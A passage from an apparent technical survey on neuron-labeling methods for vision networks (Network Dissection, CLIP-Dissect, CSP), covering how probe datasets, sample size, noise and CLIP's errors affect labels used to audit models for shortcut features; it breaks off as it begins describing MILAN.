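Researchers look for concepts in single neurons and also in directions, which are weighted combinations of all the neurons in a layer. To find the direction for "dog", they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with dogs from those of other images. The classifier's weights form the direction, called a concept vector.

If a network had one direction for each concept, two probe datasets should lead to roughly the same vector. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two datasets combined. The cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions, averaged about 0.08 (0.078 in the paper's text, 0.087 in a table). It reached 0.267 for "ceiling" and was slightly negative for "rock". Two random directions in the layer's 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero,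 so 0.08 is not much better than chance.

The vectors were good at separating images with a concept from images without it in their own datasets, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But a layer with hundreds of neurons offers many ways to separate them, and the classifier can use whatever accompanies the concept in those images. A high AUC within one dataset is therefore poor evidence that the vector captures the concept itself.

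Concept vectors vary partly by chance, because the usual procedure compares the concept's images with a random sample of others, and a new sample gives a new vector. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The paper's experiments on images, tables and text agreed with this result.

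More random images can't remove the difference between ADE20k and Pascal, because as N grows, each vector converges to a direction that depends on where the images came from. The position of a concept in the picture can also matter. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) examined this by learning vectors for "stripes" from artificial images made for the paper, with the stripes only on the left, only on the right, or anywhere. This could be a problem for X-rays, where a marking often appears in the same corner of every image.

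### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

The probe dataset also determines which concepts an explanation can use, and many seem to be poor candidates. An explanation such as "the network recognizes bathrooms by their toilets" assumes the network can recognize toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to detect Broden's concepts from the features of a ResNet18. They measured success with average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above the others, and adjusted it so that scores for rare and common concepts were comparable.

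The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes they are supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the top concepts in its explanation included "toilet" at 39.9%, "shower" at 18.8% and "bathtub" at 11.1%. The gap was wider for the bird classifier, with a median of 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation should only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which may be too strict. A network could combine several weak clues to recognize bathrooms well, even if it often failed to detect each fixture. The comparison also favors the classes, because the network was trained to recognize them, whereas the concept classifiers use features it learned for another purpose. Still, a low score for a concept is a reason to doubt a label that uses it. If a network can barely detect bathtubs,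 a neuron labeled "bathtub" may respond to something that tends to appear near them, such as white tiles.

### The same effect in text

Labels also depend on the probe data in language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora suggested a clear interpretation because they asked about the meaning of songs. But the top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

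Across four collections of text, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also saw one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which there is no particular reason to expect the network to use. So a clear pattern among the top examples doesn't show that a neuron represents anything.

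Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because each collection occupies its own region of the model's internal space. Sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things, so the top ten sentences for any direction look alike. They also attribute it to the annotators, some of whom found patterns far more often than others.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets. Chance alone would produce almost no pairs like these, so some neurons do respond to the same thing across all four. But a trend found in one dataset is much more likely to be specific to that dataset.

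Image networks may behave differently from BERT, and the BERT study used only ten examples per neuron, while Network Dissection scores a label on the whole dataset. Even so, Network Dissection's labels changed for about half of the neurons when the probe images changed. The BERT study's advice to test an interpretation on several datasets seems to apply to image networks too.

### A bird classifier labeled "pool table"

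La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used probe images that had little to do with the network's task. They studied a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart. They had no suitable concept annotations for the bird photographs, so they probed the network with ADE20k, which has them, as many people would.

The labels for the neurons' highest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, though the bird photographs contain neither. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute these labels to hallucinations, meaning that the network is reacting to objects that weren't in its training data. The IoU for "pool table" would be very high for Network Dissection, where the best neuron in MIT CSAIL's published layer reached 0.19. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because La Rosa and Gilpin split each neuron's activations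 into five ranges and score them separately. Still, a label can have a high IoU and be misleading if the probe images are the wrong ones.

The neurons do respond to pool tables in ADE20k, so the labels are accurate in that sense, but they wouldn't help someone find out why the classifier confuses two species of sparrow.

La Rosa and Gilpin then probed the network with bird photographs, using a segmentation model to mark the concepts instead of human annotators. They asked 100 people to rate the labels from 1 to 5:

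| Probe images | Do the concepts appear in the images? | Are they relevant to the task? |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20k, annotated by people | 3.17 | 1.51 |
| Bird photographs, annotated by a model | 3.32 | 4.30 |

Some of the improvement in relevance comes from the vocabulary, which La Rosa and Gilpin adapted to birds. The first column is more worrying because people found that the ADE20k labels fitted the images almost as well as the labels from bird photographs did. People often check a neuron's label by looking at the images that activate it, but this check will probably miss this kind of error if the images come from the same probe dataset as the label.

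Switching to the model's own images solved the problem of limited probe images, but it meant replacing human annotations with a segmentation model's, which can introduce another problem. On ADE20k, where both kinds of annotation were available, labels based on the segmentation model shared only 56% of their concepts with labels based on human annotations in the highest range of activations.

### How many images are enough?

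Even with images of the right kind, a small sample can favor the wrong label by chance. Yan and colleagues treat the probe images as a random sample and work out how far a label's score on that sample can be from its true score, the score it would have on an unlimited supply of similar images.

For a single label, standard results in statistics give a margin of error $r$ that holds with a chosen confidence. But a labeling method picks the best of many candidates, and with 20,000 candidates a few will look better than they are. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the permitted probability of failure, $\delta$, by the number of concepts in the vocabulary, $|C|$. For AUC, the margin becomes

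$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of probe images and $\rho$ is the share of them that contain the concept.

Take 50,000 images, which is the size of ImageNet's validation set, a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and 95% confidence, so that $\delta$ is 0.05. The logarithm is then $\ln(800{,}000)$, or about 13.6. The rest depends on how common the concept is:

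| Share of images with the concept | Number of images | Margin $r$ | Possible loss $2r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The last column gives the guaranteed limit on how far the chosen label's true AUC can fall below that of the best label in the vocabulary. The limit is $2r$ because the chosen label's measured AUC may be too high by $r$ and the best label's too low by $r$. A limit of 0.08 is tolerable, but a limit of 0.74 is worthless because even if the best label were perfect, the chosen one could have an AUC of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.5 from guessing.

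This is a particular problem for audits because shortcut features are often rare. Suppose "lung opacity" appears in 10% of the probe X-rays and has a measured AUC of 0.85, while "hospital marking" appears in 0.1% and has a measured AUC of 0.80. The true value for "lung opacity" lies between 0.81 and 0.89, but for "hospital marking" it could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1. The method would report "lung opacity", even though the marking may be the better label. To reduce the margin of error for the marking to 0.04, the auditor would need about 4.5 million X-rays or a way to collect more images with the marking.

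Shrinking the vocabulary helps much less. Going from 20,000 words to 1,000 reduces the margin by only about 12%, because the margin depends on vocabulary size only through its logarithm. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many images.

These figures are worst cases, and real errors are usually smaller. When Yan and colleagues tested the output neurons of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, AUC became accurate much faster than it had on artificial data. They suggest this is because output neurons are unusually good at separating their own class from the rest. Hidden neurons may not separate their concepts as well, so AUC may become accurate more slowly for them.

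Switching to another measure only partly solves the problem. In a simulation with a concept that appeared in one image in 1,000, Yan and colleagues found that IoU settled much faster than AUC. The margin for IoU depends on the number of images where the neuron is active or the concept is present. If the neuron is active on 5% of the 50,000 images, that number is at least 2,500, and the margin is about 0.05. But if the concept appears in only 0.1% of images, the IoU can't be above 0.02, so the margin is more than twice the highest score the label could get.

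Plain accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, settled down faster than any other measure. Despite this precision, it is a bad way to choose a label. This neuron is inactive on 95% of the images, so a word that describes none of them would be 95% accurate.

Yan and colleagues also ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 images. Over the four runs, it labeled one neuron "merchandising", "slogan" and, twice, "signage". It labeled another "sculpture", "reptiles" and, twice, "python". They judged the labels more accurate with more images. These are selected examples, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

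### Resampling the images

Most auditors have only one probe dataset and can't easily collect another. They can still find out how much a label depends on the particular images in it, by using the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. Yan and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. Draw images at random from the probe dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
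2. Run the labeling method on the new set and note the label.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Put the most frequent label in a set, then the next most frequent, and so on, until the labels in the set account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The auditor gets a short list of candidate labels instead of one word. This takes only modest extra computation for CLIP-Dissect, because the networks process each image only once. In one test, a hundred repetitions added about 30% to the running time.

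Yan and colleagues compared two labeling methods on three networks. The table shows how often the most frequent label won, and how many labels it took on average to cover 90% of the runs:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
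| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

On ResNet-50, about a third of CLIP-Dissect's runs gave a label other than the most frequent one. Network Dissection was more stable there, which Yan and colleagues attribute to its use of a concept's location in the image. But on ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, Network Dissection gave its most frequent label in little more than a quarter of runs.

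An unstable label isn't necessarily wrong. If some runs return "reptiles" and others "python", the auditor still has a good idea of what the neuron does. But an auditor who saw only one label would have missed the most important fact about the neuron if the runs were split between "lung opacity" and "hospital marking".

Yan and colleagues also prove that the set is very unlikely to leave out the right concept if each run has a good chance of picking it. The right concept should then win many of the 100 runs, while any concept outside the set won at most five. The guarantee gets stronger as each run's chance of success rises.

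That chance depends on how much higher the right concept's AUC is than the next highest. With the figures used above and a concept in 10% of the images, the right concept's AUC has to be about 0.08 higher than every other concept's for the theory to guarantee a 95% chance of success in a run. A list of 20,000 English words contains many near-synonyms whose scores will be closer than that, so the guarantee is of little use for them.

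### What the guarantees assume

The guarantee about the set holds only if the vocabulary contains the right concept. The margin of error doesn't require this, but it compares the chosen label only with the best one in the vocabulary, which may be a poor description.

The theory also assumes that the probe images are random draws from the images the auditor cares about. Resampling can't test this assumption, because every new set comes from the same collection. A hundred runs on ADE20k might all label neuron 239 "pool table", and a hundred runs on Pascal might all label it "horse". The label would look perfectly stable in both cases. The results of Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that agreement between datasets is much harder to get than stability within one.

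In an extreme case, all the probe X-rays come from one hospital and carry its marking. There are no images without the marking to compare with, so $\rho$ is 1, the denominator in the formula is zero, and the AUC for "hospital marking" is undefined. A clinician who audits a model with images from their own hospital could miss this shortcut however many X-rays they use. Features that always occur together in the probe images cause a related problem.

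Finally, the theory does not account for errors in the labeler's verdicts $c(x)$. If the labeler overlooks half of the markings, adding images only brings the measured score closer to the wrong value.

### Noise in the images

Labels can also change when the probe images look the same to the human eye. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to every probe image and relabeled the neurons of VGG16, an older convolutional network trained on Places365. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which shifts a typical pixel by about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

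In the network's last convolutional layer, this noise changed 28.7% of the descriptions from MILAN, the captioning system, but only 6.1% of the labels from Network Dissection. Raising the noise's standard deviation to 0.05, which Srivastava and colleagues say still leaves the images looking unchanged, increased these figures to 41.8% and 17.6%. Earlier layers were more stable. At a standard deviation of 0.02, Network Dissection's labels changed for about 1% of the neurons one block earlier, and for none in the block before that.

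Srivastava and colleagues counted changes differently for the two methods, so the comparison between them is only rough. For Network Dissection, any new word counts as a change. MILAN writes free text, so they counted a description as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a cut-off. They judged 500 pairs of descriptions by hand and set the cut-off where it missed a real change as often as it flagged a false one. Some of MILAN's 28.7% will therefore be rewordings of the original description.

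MILAN may really be more sensitive, though, because it describes only the top-activating images. Noise that slightly alters a neuron's activations can replace several of these images, whereas Network Dissection adds up its scores over the whole dataset. If so, the labels most at risk are those where two concepts were nearly tied, and relabeling the neurons with a little noise would be an easy way to find them.

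Srivastava and colleagues also showed that someone with access to the probe images can deliberately change the labels, so auditors have good reason not to rely on images supplied by the developer of the model they are checking.

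## When does a CLIP-based label describe CLIP instead of the network?

CLIP-Dissect lets users choose any vocabulary and probe images because it uses CLIP to identify what each image contains. A neuron's label therefore depends on CLIP's strengths and weaknesses as well as on the neuron.

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts the encoders so that each image's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. But a caption doesn't always name what is visible in its image. It may mention a beach when the image shows only a parasol.

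### From CLIP's scores to a label

CLIP-Dissect works as follows:

1. Pass every probe image and every word in the vocabulary through CLIP. The inner product of the vectors for image $i$ and word $j$, which is CLIP's score for how well they match, goes into a matrix as entry $P_{i,j}$. The network under study plays no part in this step.
2. Show the images to the network and record the neuron's activation on each one, averaged over all positions in the activation map. This gives the neuron's activation vector.
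3. Turn each row of $P$ into probabilities with a softmax, which makes the scores for one image positive and scales them to add up to 1. The result, $p(t \mid x)$, is the probability CLIP gives to word $t$ for image $x$ when it has to choose one word from the list.
4. Score every word with a measure called SoftWPMI, short for soft weighted pointwise mutual information, and choose the word with the highest score.

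For word $t$ and neuron $k$ in a layer of $K$ neurons, the measure is

$$\mathrm{score}(t,k) = \log S_k(t) - \lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} S_j(t)\Big)$$

$$S_k(t) = \prod_x \big[\,1 + w_k(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\,\big]$$

The weight $w_k(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ is an example of what the neuron responds to. Oikarinen and Weng rank the images by how strongly they activate the neuron. The weight falls steadily from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all the others. An image with a weight of 0 has no effect because it multiplies the product by 1.

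If CLIP gives the word a probability of 0 on the top image, that image multiplies the product by 0.002, which lowers the score a lot but doesn't rule the word out. In the hard version of the measure, where every weight is 0 or 1, a single such image would rule it out.

The second term corrects for words that score highly for every neuron. Oikarinen and Weng set $\lambda$ to 1, so the score is the natural logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is how well the word fits this neuron's images divided by how well it fits those of the average neuron in the layer. If "photograph" fits every neuron's images equally well, its ratio is 1 and its score is 0. A word with a ratio of 50 scores 3.9.

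CLIP-Dissect's accuracy depends heavily on the similarity measure. With SoftWPMI, it found the exact class name for about 95% of ResNet-50's output neurons. With plain cosine similarity between the activation vector and a column of $P$, it found it for only 15.9%, probably because cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron.

The correction could also hide a widespread shortcut. Suppose a hospital marking appears in the top-activating images of most neurons in one layer of a pneumonia model. The label "hospital marking" then fits the average neuron well, so the correction lowers that label's score for every neuron in the layer. The marking would be more likely to appear in the labels if only a few neurons responded to it.

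### What the label takes from the network

The network affects the formula only through the weights, which depend only on which 100 images activate each neuron most and in what order. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the other 49,900 have no effect on a neuron's own product. The weights also don't account for where in an image the neuron responds. If two neurons in a layer have the same top 100 images in the same order, they get the same label, even if one responds to a bird and the other to the branch it sits on.

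The probabilities come from CLIP alone. If CLIP gave two words the same probability on every image, they would tie for every neuron in every network. Exact ties must be rare, but when two words are nearly tied, small quirks in CLIP's scores can determine which one becomes the label.

Any labeler, including a human annotator, has this kind of influence, and it does harm only where the labeler is wrong. Researchers have demonstrated some of CLIP's errors in neuron labels and others only in CLIP itself.

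### Colors that become objects

Neurons in a network's early layers mostly respond to colors, edges and simple patterns. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, Oikarinen and Weng found that CLIP-Dissect labeled one neuron "underwater", although "blue" would probably be more accurate, and another "zebra", although it was likely just detecting stripes. A third neuron responded to white backgrounds, which its label missed. In an early layer of a ResNet-50, several neurons got the label "snorkeling", including one that MILAN described as responding to fluorescent blue and green objects.

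These errors are consistent with the formula. The most strongly blue photographs in a collection are often underwater scenes, and CLIP learned from captions, which are more likely to mention the sea than the color. CLIP-Dissect also discards the neuron's activation map, which would show whether the neuron responds to a diver or to the surrounding water.

CLIP-Dissect sometimes labels simple features correctly. It named several color neurons "green", "purple" or "red", and it identified a text neuron that MILAN missed. Human annotators also described the blue neuron as "underwater", so this mistake isn't unique to CLIP.

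An auditor who reads the label "snorkeling" might conclude that a fish classifier relies on the divers in its training photographs. That conclusion would be wrong if the neuron responds to blue, though the classifier could still be using blue water as a shortcut.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Without a minimum score, CLIP-Dissect labels even neurons that have no describable function. It labeled one neuron in the ResNet-152 "music", though neither MILAN nor human annotators could find a clear concept for it. A list of common English words includes many that don't refer to anything visible, and CLIP's text encoder produces a vector for each.

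CLIP-based labeling can assign object names to neurons even in a network with random weights. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to a model trained on video from a camera worn by a small child. They used a vocabulary of 30,427 words and probe images that included photographs of single objects from 200 classes on white backgrounds. Just under 50% of the class names appeared as neuron labels for the trained model, compared with about 28% for the same network with random weights.

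Labels for neurons in a network with random weights can't reflect anything the network learned. But random filters still respond more to some colors and shapes than to others, so a neuron's top images may all be round and orange, and CLIP will assign them a label.

The 28% includes every class name that appears at least once, so it isn't the share of labels that are wrong. A network with thousands of neurons has many chances to produce a common object name. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are spurious, and they ran a second test of whether a labeled neuron could identify the right object among four pictures. The trained model's neurons succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but the pictures came from the same collection as the probe images, which makes the test easier.

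A minimum score removes some of the bad labels. Oikarinen and Weng chose a cut-off of 0.16, which 77.8% of the neurons they studied in ResNet-50 passed. In the two networks whose labels they rated by hand, labels above the cut-off averaged 0.75 out of 1, and those below it averaged 0.53. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), a study of vision transformers, also adds a threshold because some neurons may not have a clear label.

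But the score measures how well a neuron's top images match CLIP's outputs, so it can be high when CLIP is consistently wrong. Oikarinen and Weng present the "snorkeling" neurons as among the most interpretable in their layer.

### Concepts that no probe image contains

CLIP-Dissect can name a concept that none of the probe images show. Oikarinen and Weng labeled ResNet-50's output neurons with images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. The method still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified the neurons for two kinds of heron using pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

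The correction term helps explain this. A picture of a dolphin presumably gets a low probability for "little blue heron". But the phrase only has to fit this neuron's images better than it fits other neurons' images, and a gray-blue animal near water may be enough for that.

Network Dissection can't label a neuron with a concept that appears in no probe image, because that concept's IoU is zero. A CLIP-based method can, which could be valuable to an auditor whose probe images lack a shortcut feature. It is also risky, since the method got the other 72 dog neurons and 37 bird neurons wrong. Looking at the top-activating images wouldn't help the auditor tell the correct labels from the wrong ones. Someone who saw dolphins and dinosaurs would probably reject the correct label, "little blue heron".

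### When CLIP sees what isn't there

CLIP's score for a concept can also reflect things that usually accompany it. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP for this as a component of concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a list of concepts and then predict its class from those scores.

Researchers collected three groups of images for each concept, such as a bird's beak. The first showed a class with the concept visible, the second showed the same class without the concept visible, and the third showed a different class that lacks it. The second group got a higher average score than the first in 40% of comparisons for everyday objects and for the architecture of monuments, and in 50% for birds, which is no better than chance.

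On the bird photographs, CLIP's average score for a part was 15.58 with the part visible and 15.61 without it. The average fell to 12.73 for the different class. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on the kind of object in the picture.

Kazmierczak and colleagues didn't label any neurons, but CLIP-Dissect uses the same kind of score, so I expect it to have the same problem. Averaging over a neuron's top 100 images would reduce random errors, but the CLIP errors in question depend on the class. If pictures of ducks score highly for "lake" even when the ducks are on grass, a neuron that detects ducks could get the label "lake". An auditor would then suspect a shortcut that the neuron doesn't use.

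### Ambiguous words and written text

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked inside CLIP for the causes of its errors. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal vector into a few components from a large learned set. Theirs had 30,000 components, with at most 64 active for any image. The components tend to be easier to interpret than CLIP's own neurons.

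To find components that CLIP uses in unexpected ways, they did the following:

1. Multiply a component's activation by the gradient of CLIP's image-text score with respect to that activation. This estimates how much the score would fall without the component.
2. Calculate the component's usual contribution on images that really show the class.
3. Find images of other things that also score highly for the class, and flag any component that contributes far more than usual, by at least three standard deviations.
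4. Inspect the flagged components by hand.

More than 220 CLIP failures came from four sources: words with several meanings, such as "crane"; compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"; text written in the image; and features that merely accompany a class. Larger versions of CLIP still made these errors, but fewer of them. Adding words like "an image of" to the prompt helped more with written text than with ambiguous words.

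Dreyer and colleagues also used a version of CLIP to name the components, and acknowledge that these names could suffer from the same ambiguities.

These results concern CLIP, and the study didn't measure how often such errors end up in the labels of other networks. But single-word labels seem especially prone to ambiguity, because nothing in the label shows which meaning applies. "Crane" could describe a neuron for birds or one for building sites. Written text could also cause errors if, for example, a watermark contains a place name. CLIP may then score the image for that place, and the label would name the place instead of the watermark.

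CLIP-type models also reportedly make little use of word order or of which adjective belongs to which noun. This hardly affects single-word labels, but it could affect longer ones such as "cat in carton".

Removing the parts of CLIP that cause errors may also make it less useful. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) examined CLIP's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, and identified those that most consistently represented a single concept, such as "animals" or "people". They report that these heads learn spurious correlations that amplify social biases. But switching these heads off reduced one CLIP version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.1% to 63.9%, while switching off the least consistent heads only reduced it to 76.4%.

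### Comparing images that do and don't activate the neuron

Bouanani and colleagues developed Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) to separate a concept from whatever usually accompanies it. CSP builds on SemanticLens, the method used to audit the "ox" class. SemanticLens averages the CLIP vectors of a neuron's top-activating images and chooses the word closest to that average. If most of those images show a cat in a carton, the average reflects both the cat and the carton.

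CSP pairs each top-activating image $x^+$ with a contrastive example $x^-$. This is the image most similar to $x^+$ in CLIP's space among those on which the neuron's activation is below its mean. For a cat in a carton, it might be a cat on a sofa. The method then subtracts what the two images have in common:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma \,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\, \phi(x^-)$$

Here $\phi$ is the image's CLIP vector, scaled to length 1, and $\gamma$ sets how much to subtract, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). CSP sums the results for all pairs, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron more strongly, and chooses the closest word.

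Suppose "cat" and "carton" are perpendicular directions and the activating image is 0.8 parts cat and 0.6 parts carton. Without contrast, "cat" scores 0.8 and "carton" scores 0.6, so the label is "cat". If the contrastive image is pure cat, setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the cat component and leaves 0.6 for "carton". Any $\gamma$ above 0.25 makes "carton" score higher than "cat".

Contrastive examples can also improve the list of candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues gave a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, nine activating images per neuron and asked for three shared concepts. In a second version, they added the nine contrastive images and asked for shared concepts missing from the contrastive images. For 200 units, the number of different labels rose from 390 to 529 out of 600.

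### Does contrast give better labels?

Bouanani and colleagues judged the labels by three measures. The first, Diffusion Mean Activation (DMA), is the neuron's average activation on pictures generated from the label, as a percentage of its highest activation on the probe images. The second is the AUC for telling those pictures from 500 random photographs. The third, the simulation correlation score (SCS), is the correlation between the neuron's activations on real photographs and SigLIP's scores for how well each photograph matches the label. SigLIP is another CLIP-type model.

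In each of four models, 200 units were labeled using ImageNet images and a list of ImageNet-21k class names. The table gives the DMA without generated candidate labels and with $\gamma$ set to 1. Linear Explanations fits concepts to the neuron's whole range of activations.

| Units from | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Linear Explanations | CSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 34.6 | 37.1 |
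| ResNet-50 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 31.0 | 34.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder on CLIP (Top-K) | 53.2 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 57.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder on CLIP (standard) | 33.4 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 34.7 |

CSP did best on all four, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-101 was smaller than the standard error of about two points. In a paired test over all the units, CSP was significantly better than each of the other methods. Adding the contrastive candidate labels raised DMA by about 10% on average across the methods.

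The improvement depends on the measure. CSP's average AUC was 0.87, the same as Linear Explanations and slightly above CLIP-Dissect's 0.84. On SCS, Linear Explanations scored highest at 27.6%, followed by CSP at 24.2% and CLIP-Dissect at 23.7%. CSP therefore seems good at finding what activates a neuron most, but not at describing its whole range. I give DMA more weight here because it measures the network's own response, while SCS relies on the outputs of another CLIP-type model.

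CSP worked as intended on one unit. Almost all of the unit's top images contained a spider, and other methods labeled it "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures of spiders didn't activate it strongly. The contrastive images contained spiders and insects but no webs, and CSP chose the label "spider web". Pictures of webs did activate the unit strongly.

CSP can also subtract too much. For one unit that the other methods correctly labeled "elephant", CSP chose "elephant tree", which is a plant. The contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat, so CSP removed what elephants share with those animals. Reducing $\gamma$ to 0.5 changed the label to "African elephant". CLIP's trouble with compound nouns may also have contributed, by matching "elephant tree" to pictures of elephants.

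Contrast works only if CLIP encodes the difference between the two images. Suppose a neuron responds to a hospital marking on an X-ray that CLIP doesn't encode. The best contrastive example would be a similar X-ray without the marking, but CLIP's vectors for the two X-rays would be almost identical, so subtracting one from the other would leave mostly noise. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits CLIP's blind spots.

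### Skin lesions and other specialist images

Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and they give astronomical images as an example of where it may fail. An obvious remedy is to use a CLIP-type model trained for the relevant field, which Bouanani and colleagues tried with photographs of skin lesions.

They studied 64 units from a sparse autoencoder trained on WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for diagnosing skin lesions. The basic vocabulary consisted of eight diagnoses. They added candidate labels written by GPT-5.2, because the vision-language models from their other experiments tended to write generic, non-medical ones. No suitable image generator was available, so they could only measure SCS, with a dermatology model called DermLIP as the judge. The table gives the scores in percent:

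| Method | Diagnoses only | With labels from activating images | With labels from contrastive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| CSP, $\gamma$ = 1 | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| CSP, $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

CSP came last when it used full subtraction and had only the diagnoses as candidate labels. Skin photographs look much alike, and the average similarity between the activating and contrastive images was 0.96. For a pair that similar, full subtraction leaves a vector 28% as long as the original. Half subtraction leaves 56%, and combining it with the contrastive labels gave the best score in the table. That score is about one standard error above CLIP-Dissect's, which is weak evidence that CSP works better on these images.

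Several methods labeled one unit "trichoscopic close-up", which describes the imaging method. That label would give an auditor reason to suspect a shortcut. But the contrastive images were also trichoscopic close-ups, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks", a feature of the patient.

A specialist model can also learn shortcuts. Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on WhyLesion-CLIP's image vectors to detect melanoma, and found that two of the most influential components encoded a red or pink background. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had learned to treat redness as a sign that a lesion wasn't melanoma. They trained a second classifier on vectors with random changes along the "red" direction, and adding red reduced its accuracy on melanomas by only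 about 5 percentage points.

This shows that the vectors contain the cue and that a classifier can exploit it, but not that the model's image-text scores use it. Still, Bouanani and colleagues appear to have used WhyLesion-CLIP both as the model under study and as the labeler. If such a model places red backgrounds close to a harmless diagnosis, it could name a redness component after that diagnosis, and the audit would miss the shortcut.

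### Would another labeler choose another label?

Besides allowing a free vocabulary and needing no annotations, CLIP labelers are faster. Network Dissection took over four hours to label the layers that CLIP-Dissect labeled in four minutes.

The labels also contain useful information about hidden neurons. Oikarinen and Weng took the hidden neuron that contributed most to each prediction and guessed the image's class from that neuron's label alone. The guess was correct for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

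In a separate survey, people gave CLIP-Dissect's labels an average of 3.57 out of 5 for how well they matched the top images. They gave randomly chosen words 2.61, so the labels were clearly better than chance, but the raters were generous.

Most of these results come from networks trained on ImageNet or on photographs of places, which CLIP handles well, so they are weaker evidence about watermarks, hospital markings or background color.

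A direct test of CLIP's influence would replace CLIP with another labeler and keep the network, images, vocabulary and similarity measure the same. Oikarinen and Weng note that their algorithm allows this without any other changes, but their experiments vary everything except CLIP. Their comparison with Network Dissection on Broden changes both the labeler and the similarity measure. La Rosa and Gilpin came closer when they replaced ADE20k's human annotations with a segmentation model's, which changed many of the concepts in the labels.

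Auditors can run this test themselves by recalculating $P$ with a second CLIP-type model and reusing the recorded activations. If a neuron's label changes to something unrelated, at least one of the labels reflects the labeler more than the neuron. An unchanged label is weaker evidence that the label is right, because the CLIP versions that Dreyer and colleagues tested had the same kinds of failure. Agreement with a different kind of labeler, such as a human annotator, would be stronger evidence.

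## What do captioning models and human annotators leave out or invent?

A captioning model writes its own description of a neuron, so it needs no list of candidate words. MILAN, the captioning system in several of the earlier comparisons, learned from descriptions that people wrote. Its labels can be wrong because of what those people wrote or because the model imitates them badly.

### How MILAN describes a neuron

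Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built MILAN as follows:

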